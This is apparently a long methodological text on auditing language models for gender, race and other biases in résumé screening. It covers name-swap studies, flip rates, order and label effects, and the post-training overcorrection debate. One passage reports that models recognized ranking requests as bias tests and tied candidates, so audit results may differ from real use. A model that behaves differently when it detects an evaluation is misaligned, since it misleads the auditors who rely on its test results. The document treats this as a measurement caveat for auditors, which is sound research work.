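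The Mexican study *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026) tested GPT-4o on complete résumés. The researchers generated about 2,350 artificial résumés for each of six occupations. GPT-4o scored each one from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers switched the first name and stated gender.

| Occupation | Women's résumés relabeled as men's | Men's résumés relabeled as women's | Women among the top-scoring 2% |
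|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | −0.30 | +0.25 | 60% |
| Nurse | −0.26 | +0.25 | 74% |
| Cleaning supervisor | −0.17 | +0.12 | 66% |
| Chief financial officer | −0.11 | +0.07 | 60% |
| Software developer | −0.06 | +0.09 | 49% |
| Truck driver | +0.15 | +0.07 | 47% |

A preference for women appears as a loss in the second column and a gain in the third. GPT-4o favored women in five occupations, and the preference was about three times as strong for nurses and teachers as for software developers. The paper's results show that the model favored women who applied as developers, although its introduction says the model penalized them.

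Truck driver is the only occupation for which the preference may be reversed, and the evidence for that is weak. Both sets of résumés scored higher after the switch, which a change of gender alone can't easily explain. The model may have scored truck drivers about 0.1 points higher in the second round regardless of gender. Removing that shift leaves an advantage for men of roughly 0.04 points, which would not be statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the size of the preference depends on the occupation, but not that its direction does.

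The last column shows why small differences in scores matter. In nursing, where the preference for women was a quarter of a point, women took 35 of the 47 places in the top 2% of résumés, an SRR of about 1.5. With only 47 places, the figures for developers and truck drivers can't be distinguished from parity.

### Decisions that flip when the name changes

Even within one job, a model can select equal numbers from each group while many of its individual decisions depend on the name. The *flip rate* is the share of candidates whose outcome changes when only the name, or another demographic cue, changes. Suppose two models each assess 100 résumés twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

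| | Pass under both names | Pass only as a man | Pass only as a woman | Fail under both | Women's SRR | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0% |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 1 | 40% |

Both models pass 50 men and 50 women. The name never changes Model A's decision, but it changes Model B's decision on 40 of the 100 résumés. The ratio depends on the difference between the two middle columns, and the flip rate depends on their sum.

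Real audits have found milder versions of Model B. In the name-swap study by Gao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 48,048 pairs of profiles that differed in gender. It advanced only the man in 1,873 pairs and only the woman in 1,886. The impact ratio is 0.999, and the flip rate is 7.8%.

A flip rate also has to be read against the selection rate. If a model selects 10% of candidates under each name, the flip rate can't exceed 20%, because at most 10% can pass only under the first name and 10% only under the second. For race, GPT-oss-120b had an impact ratio of 0.99 and a flip rate of 11.7%. The model advanced only about 13% of profiles, so over 40% of those it advanced under a White name would have failed under the Black name they were paired with.

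These flips don't prove that race or gender mattered. The two names in a pair differ in other ways, and a model may also change its answer when nothing has changed. Model B's results could arise in at least two ways:

- The model always gives the same answers, but it prefers men for 20 of the résumés and women for another 20.
- The model ignores names. It always passes 10 of the résumés, always fails another 10 and in effect tosses a coin for the other 80.

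Both models produce the counts in the table, though the second does so only on average. Rerunning the same résumés under the same names would distinguish them, because the first model would repeat every decision and the second would change about 40% of them.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this background rate for AI agents that make clinical decisions. The researchers gave a model the same 16 invented patients ten times each. Its decisions differed between two identical runs 8.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran themselves, but decisions from a model they accessed through a provider still varied. Gao and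 colleagues used temperature 0 and did not report a background rate, so some of their flips may be noise.

A flip rate close to the background rate is not reassuring, though. For a yes-or-no decision with some randomness, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = background rate + (difference in selection probability)²

where the background rate is the average for the two names. Suppose a model passes a résumé 50% of the time under one name and 60% under the other. The background rate is 49% and the expected flip rate is 50%. A 10-point advantage adds only one point to the flip rate, so an auditor could easily miss it. A test of direction, such as McNemar's, would be much better at detecting a consistent advantage, but it can miss effects that cancel. Finding those requires several runs of each résumé under each name.

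Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, define the flip rate as the share of candidates who enter or leave the top K when the auditor adds a demographic cue to their résumés. They rank all the résumés with the cue against each other and compare that ranking with the one for the originals. Because both shortlists have K places, the number of candidates who enter always equals the number who leave. They apply McNemar's test to these flips, but the test compares those two numbers, so it can never detect a difference in this design, although the flip rate is still informative.

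Flips can also begin before anyone makes a decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under names that suggested eight combinations of race and gender. On average, the groups' summaries were almost identical in length and tone, but the wording varied more when the name changed than when only the random seed did. When another model made simulated hiring judgments from the summaries, the name affected individual outcomes without consistently favoring a group, a pattern they call *symmetric instability* that an audit comparing group averages can miss.

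A large score difference on a single résumé is weak evidence of bias by itself. *Can AI Judge You?* found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. But DeepSeek scored an orthopedic surgeon's résumé 30 under one such surname and 70 under a comparison surname. The model may have reacted to the surname or produced an erratic score, and only repeated runs could show which.

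### The cost of splitting the data

Splitting the data makes every ratio less precise. Suppose a fair tool selects half of 10,000 men and half of 10,000 women. The 95% interval for the impact ratio is about 0.97–1.03. If the applicants are spread evenly over 100 jobs, the interval for a typical job is 0.76–1.32. If each job's applicants are also split into four equal racial groups, the interval widens to 0.57–1.74.

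False alarms from the four-fifths rule also become common, affecting about one job in ten when each job has 100 men and 100 women. Significance tests and corrections remove most of these false alarms, but they also miss real disparities in jobs with few people.

In the pymetrics results, the positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants received an average of about 490 applications from them, compared with an average of no more than 200 across all tested positions. Positions with more applicants may really have had larger disparities, but the test was also more likely to detect a disparity where there was more data. The 10.6% is therefore better read as the share of positions where a large disparity could be detected than as the share that had one.

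Splitting by more than one characteristic can be worthwhile despite the noise. In one analysis, 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase comes from a stricter comparison, because the analysis measures each combination of race and gender against the most selected combination rather than against men.

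An auditor can also test for variation between jobs without judging each job separately. Suppose the log impact ratios from 100 jobs average 0, which is parity, and have a standard deviation of 0.25. If each ratio has a standard error of 0.14 on the log scale, chance accounts for about 0.02 of the total variance of 0.0625. The remaining 0.0425 corresponds to a true standard deviation of 0.21, so the true ratios in about two thirds of the jobs would lie between 0.81 and 1.23. That would be strong evidence that the average hides unequal treatment, even if few jobs had a statistically significant result on their own.

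The same figures also help estimate the ratios for single jobs. About 68% of the observed variance is real (0.0425 out of 0.0625), so a sensible estimate moves each log ratio 32% of the way toward the average. A measured ratio of 0.67 would become 0.76. This *partial pooling* reduces false alarms, but it can also make a very biased small job look ordinary, so an auditor should collect more data on the jobs with the most extreme ratios before clearing them.

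## Does a ratio away from 1 show that the model responded to the demographic cue?

A ratio away from 1 does not by itself show that the model responded to the demographic cue. A ratio from real hiring records can differ from 1 because the candidates differ. Even in a name-swap experiment, a gap can come from the order of the candidates or from the social class that a name suggests. Balanced experiments show that many language models respond to gender, usually weakly and often in women's favor.

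### What real records cannot separate

Suppose a model ignores sex and selects 60% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have experience, the model selects 40 men and 32 women, an impact ratio of 0.80. A name-swap experiment would give a ratio of exactly 1, because changing the names on the same résumés would not change the model's selections.

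An analyst who knows each applicant's experience would also find parity when comparing applicants with equal experience. But records rarely include everything in the model's input, and adjusting for experience can hide a problem. If the model overvalues a type of experience that mostly men have, comparing only people with equal experience removes the resulting disparity.

The cause matters less when the question is whether outcomes are unequal. Eight more women would have advanced at the men's rate, whatever caused the gap. Under the US guidelines, the employer may still have to show that the job requires the experience. A name-swap experiment can't show this, so a ratio of 1 in that experiment would not justify a requirement the job doesn't need.

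### Teaching applicants in Texas

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tried both methods on the same applications. Through a public records request, they obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. Of these applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic. GPT-3.5 read each résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

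The researchers first calculated impact ratios from the real applications, counting everyone at or above a cutoff as selected. With a cutoff of 5, women were selected at a higher rate than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than White applicants. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants had the higher rate, and the rates for men and women were close. With a cutoff of 3, which nearly everyone reached, all the ratios were near 1. The estimates at the higher cutoffs were too imprecise for firm conclusions. If a fifth of each group had scored 5, a ratio of exactly 1 between Black and White applicants would have had a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 1.35.

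They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, titles, pronouns and colleges. They drew the names from 20 pairs of first and last names per group. The original paper tested eight models. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covered a wider range, and its *Supplemental Material* lists 11, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

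The models scored women slightly higher than men, and generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than White ones. The gaps were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponded to a few percentage points in hiring rates. If 20% of men and 23% of women reached the cutoff, the impact ratio would be 1.15. Comparing the same candidate across identities made such small gaps detectable.

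The two methods can also give opposite results. On the real applications, Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so their ratio at that cutoff was 0, although the models generally scored minority names slightly higher in the experiment. Removing names and pronouns from the real applications barely changed GPT-3.5's ratios, so its response to names explains little of the disparity in that pool. The rest could reflect chance, qualifications or other traces of race and gender in the text. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the redacted applications.

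Missing scores can also create false gaps. Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable score for about 26% of the synthetic applications, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian than for White candidates. If hiring software treated a missing score as a rejection, failure rates of 24% and 30% would produce an impact ratio of 0.92 even if the scores the model did give were identical. Auditors should therefore report failed answers by group.

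### Who comes first in the prompt?

When a model chooses between two résumés, their order can affect the choice more than the names do. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, giving about 30,700 valid decisions.

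The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, which gives an SRR of 1.14 and an impact ratio of 1.32. All 22 favored women. They also picked whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. All but one preferred the first candidate, and the exception, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, preferred the second.

The preference for the first candidate did not create the preference for women, because the swaps put each sex first equally often. Without that balance, it could have. Suppose a model ignores gender and picks the first candidate 63.5% of the time. If the woman comes first in a fraction f of the pairs, the model picks her in

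0.635f + 0.365(1 − f)

of them.

| Pairs with the woman first | Women's share of picks | Women's SRR | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 52.7% | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 75% | 56.8% | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 63.5% | 1.27 | 1.74 |

A model with no gender preference would produce almost exactly the result Rozado measured if women were listed first in three quarters of the pairs. An employer could create this imbalance accidentally, for example by sorting applicants by an earlier score on which women did better.

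Labels can have the same effect. Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", and the models picked Candidate A 52.3% of the time. An analyst who knew the candidates' sexes but not their labels would have reported a preference for men, with an impact ratio of 1.10. When Rozado *counterbalanced* the labels, so that each sex was Candidate A equally often, every model returned to parity.

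With the names removed and every résumé assigned to both sexes, nothing in the prompt distinguished men from women, so any model should have returned to parity, apart from chance. The result confirms that the balancing worked and that the names caused the earlier gap. It does not show that the models would treat real men's and women's résumés alike if an employer removed the names.

Rozado's significance tests also treat the picks of men and of women as independent samples, which they are not. Correcting this lowers the overall test statistic from 34 to 24, so the overall preference for women remains statistically significant, but weaker results for individual models should be treated with more caution.

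### What else a name signals

Swapping names changes everything a model associates with them. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' decisions, reports what several models inferred when asked about the names in its audit. The models agreed completely on race and almost completely on gender, but they differed greatly on social class. One model read 93% of the Black-associated names as lower status, while Qwen read none that way. For a panel of people, the figure was 56%. No model read a White-associated name as lower status.

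A lower selection rate for the Black-associated names could therefore be a response to race, class or both. The harm to someone with such a name is the same in each case, but a developer trying to remove the bias needs to know the cause, because a model that penalizes signs of poverty would also penalize poor White applicants.

Age and familiarity cause similar problems. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favored names associated with women, older people and White people, as well as more popular names. If the women's names in an experiment are more common than the men's, part of the apparent preference for women could be a preference for familiar names. A name can also suggest that someone is foreign, so a gap between White and Asian names may involve assumptions about nationality or language skills.

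An association doesn't establish a cause, though. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes a model's tendency to link a surname with an elite university from any effect the surname has on the model's decisions. A model may associate a name with a social class without that association affecting its decisions.

Stating the attribute directly avoids some of these problems. When Rozado added a line giving each candidate's gender, women's share of the picks rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Such a line doesn't indicate age or class, so the increase suggests that the models were responding to gender itself. However, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers,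 and even the direction of the apparent bias could depend on the cue.

### Languages and hobbies

A résumé without a name can still contain demographic cues. The Singapore study *Small Changes, Big Impact* began with 100 résumés without demographic markers, each written for a different job advertisement. The researchers then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women.

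The 18 models could identify the intended groups almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.93 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender on a standard accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. For Gemini 3 Flash, languages revealed ethnicity, and its ethnicity score fell from 0.97 to 0.13 without any markers. Several weaker clues revealed gender, with a score of 0.47 from languages alone that rose to 0.77 when activities were added, then 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

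The models tended to rank Chinese men highest, and Indian and Malay candidates lowest. But a model can recognize a candidate's group without treating the candidate differently because of it, and a hobby can affect the ranking because it is relevant to the job. A robotics club, for example, may suggest technical ability as well as that the applicant is male. The researchers argue that relevance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In a further test where only the languages differed, all four models tested chose the Chinese-associated version most often. That result doesn't fully rule out relevance either, since Mandarin could be useful in many Singapore workplaces even if the advertisement doesn't mention it.

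The unmarked résumés had no section for languages and hobbies, so comparing a marked résumé with an unmarked one also measures the effect of having an extra section. In head-to-head contests, the marked résumés' average win rate was about 10 percentage points away from 50%, while the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest win rates was about 6.5 points. Comparing the groups with each other is therefore a better test of bias than comparing any one group with the unmarked version.

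### Scoring candidates or choosing between them

The same model can seem biased when it compares two candidates and fair when it scores them separately. When the 22 models in Rozado's study scored each résumé alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no model's gap was significant after correction.

The two results differ partly because they use different units. If scores follow a normal curve, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs. The model chose the woman in 56.9% of direct comparisons, so comparing directly enlarged the preference, but the separate scores could account for nearly half of it.

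In Singapore, even the direction of the gender gap depended on the format. When the models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In head-to-head comparisons, men ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, but women ranked higher among Indian and Malay candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested a claim, from a study of charitable aid, that models favor minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalize some of them when ranking them together. They found no such reversal in hiring, lending or medical decisions, although their direct test in hiring was too imprecise to rule out a reversal as large as the one reported in the aid study.

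Their experiment also shows a danger of making an audit too obvious. When the candidates in a ranking differed only in their names, or only in a hobby or neighborhood, the models tied them every time. When asked afterward what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of bias 89% of the time. A tie may therefore mean that the model is impartial, that it recognized a test, or that it followed an instruction allowing equal ranks. The researchers got usable rankings by giving the candidates different qualifications and balancing those across groups.

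### Country and pronouns together

Real applicants differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell which attribute affected a model's choice. *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to pick a team of six from groups of ten real profiles on the software site GitHub, two from each of five countries. Each model chose from each of the 100 groups ten times. The study then estimated the effects of country and pronouns on selection, adjusting for profile features such as length, education and programming languages.

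| Comparison | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria against the US | 1.46 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| *She/her* against *he/him* | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| *They/them* against *he/him* | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in selection rates when a model picks 60% of the candidates. If the models picked 60% of Americans, odds ratios of 1.39 to 1.54 would mean they picked 68% to 70% of otherwise similar Nigerians, an impact ratio of about 1.15. The penalty for *they/them* is very large by either measure. Two of the models would pick about 4% of candidates with these pronouns instead of 60%, and DeepSeek would pick about 20%.

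The paper's introduction says that Nigerians and people using *she/her* were less likely to be selected. But in its results, all three models were more likely to select Nigerians, and only GPT-4o-mini was significantly less likely to select people using *she/her*.

Nobody swapped the countries or pronouns, so the estimates depend on the adjustments. People who list different pronouns may also write different profiles, and keyword counts capture only some of those differences. The analysis also seems to treat ten runs of the same group as independent evidence. If a model made the same picks every time, the standard errors would be about 3.2 times too small. After correcting for that, none of the advantages for Nigerians would be significant, but the penalty for *they/them* would still be significant in every model.

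The published selection results also cannot show whether the attributes interact, because they give one effect for each country and one for each set of pronouns, but none for combinations such as Nigerian women. An experiment that showed each profile with every combination of country and pronouns could estimate those effects and also remove the differences between profiles.

### How to rule out the alternatives

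Each remedy deals with a particular rival explanation, so a good audit uses several.

| Remedy | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names on the same résumé | Differences between candidates | Class, age and familiarity of the names |
| Put each group in every position equally often | Preferences for a place in the list | Effects of wording and task format |
| Rotate labels such as "A" and "B" | Preferences for a label | Anything else linked to the group |
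| Use many names per group | The oddities of a single name | Associations that all the group's names share |
| Match names on class, age and familiarity | Those associations, as far as the matching succeeds | Associations nobody measured |
| Add a version with no name | Uncertainty about which group gains or loses | Cues elsewhere in the résumé |

When a study uses only a few names per group, differences between individual names can move the ratio away from 1. Suppose each name raises or lowers the selection rate by about 10% for reasons unrelated to the group. This variation alone would typically create a gap of about 14% between two groups with one name each, and about 3% with 20 names each. Gaebler and colleagues allowed for differences between individual names in a separate analysis, and their results hardly changed.

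Testing the same résumés without a name helps show whether a gap is a bonus for one group or a penalty for the other. Suppose a model passes a set of résumés 50% of the time under women's names and 45% under men's. If it passes 45% with no name, women are receiving a bonus, and if it passes 50%, men are receiving a penalty. The inference is weaker if the model treats a missing name as suspicious, so auditors often use initials or an applicant number instead.

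Balance can also be lost when an analyst uses only part of the data. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower after a change in wording. But in that subsample, the applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. Comparing scores on the same applications reduced the gap to 0.01.

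### Overcorrection or noise?

Many of these audits find small advantages for women or minority candidates, and researchers disagree about why. In the published version of their audit, Gaebler and colleagues suggested overcorrection in *post-training*, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Another explanation is that the gaps are mostly noise or byproducts of test design.

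Noise alone is unlikely to explain the gaps, because they so often point the same way. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favoring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favoring minorities. If each gender bias had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 22 agreeing would have been about one in two million. The results aren't independent, so the true chance is higher, but coincidence is still implausible. Quirks of American names can't explain every case either, since four of five models in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) significantly favored women on Japanese résumés.

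The direction is not the same in every audit. The Singapore study found advantages for Chinese and Caucasian men, and most of the open models tested by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi favored men. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, while later models favored women or showed no gap. They suggested that changes in post-training caused the difference. But GPT-3.5 favored women in the Texas audit. If the same model can favor men in one audit and women in another, a difference between model generations in a single audit is weak evidence about the effect of training.

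A better test compares a model before and after post-training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, did this for ten pairs of models, using profiles that stated each candidate's attributes directly. Their figures imply these ratios of hiring rates:

| Comparison | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 1.03 | 1.13 |
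| Black to White candidates | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Disabled to non-disabled candidates | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Post-training therefore increased the advantages for women and Black candidates, by 396% and 413% according to the paper. Those percentages are large because the initial gaps were tiny. Post-training also made the models far more responsive to everything else in the profiles, increasing the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the weight on being female or Black grew by only about 10% to 50%. Before post-training, the models barely distinguished strong candidates from weak ones, so much of the change may reflect models learning to do the task.

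Post-training made the penalty for disability worse, which also complicates the idea of a general correction in favor of disadvantaged groups. Wang and colleagues suggest the training data as an explanation. In the one model family whose data they could inspect, material about equal treatment mentioned disability less often than race or gender. That is consistent with a correction that works only for the groups it covers, but it doesn't prove that the material caused the difference.

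Other evidence suggests that the shift toward women extends beyond hiring. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed models through three stages of post-training and asked them to write about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. The odds that a model wrote the worker as a woman rose at each stage, reaching 3.1 times those of the original model, but stereotypes about particular occupations persisted.

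A model that simply preferred to name women would choose them for harms as well as benefits. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as promotions, and for harms such as layoffs and evictions. The models picked the woman for 56.4% of the benefits and 48.7% of the harms. If a general tendency to pick women and a tendency to treat them favorably add together, the first is about 2.6 percentage points and the second about 3.9. Overcorrection could explain the favorable treatment, but not the general tendency to pick women.

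A developer could test for overcorrection by post-training two copies of the same model on data that differ only in whether they include material about discrimination. If the advantage for women appeared only in the copy trained on that material, the material would be the cause.
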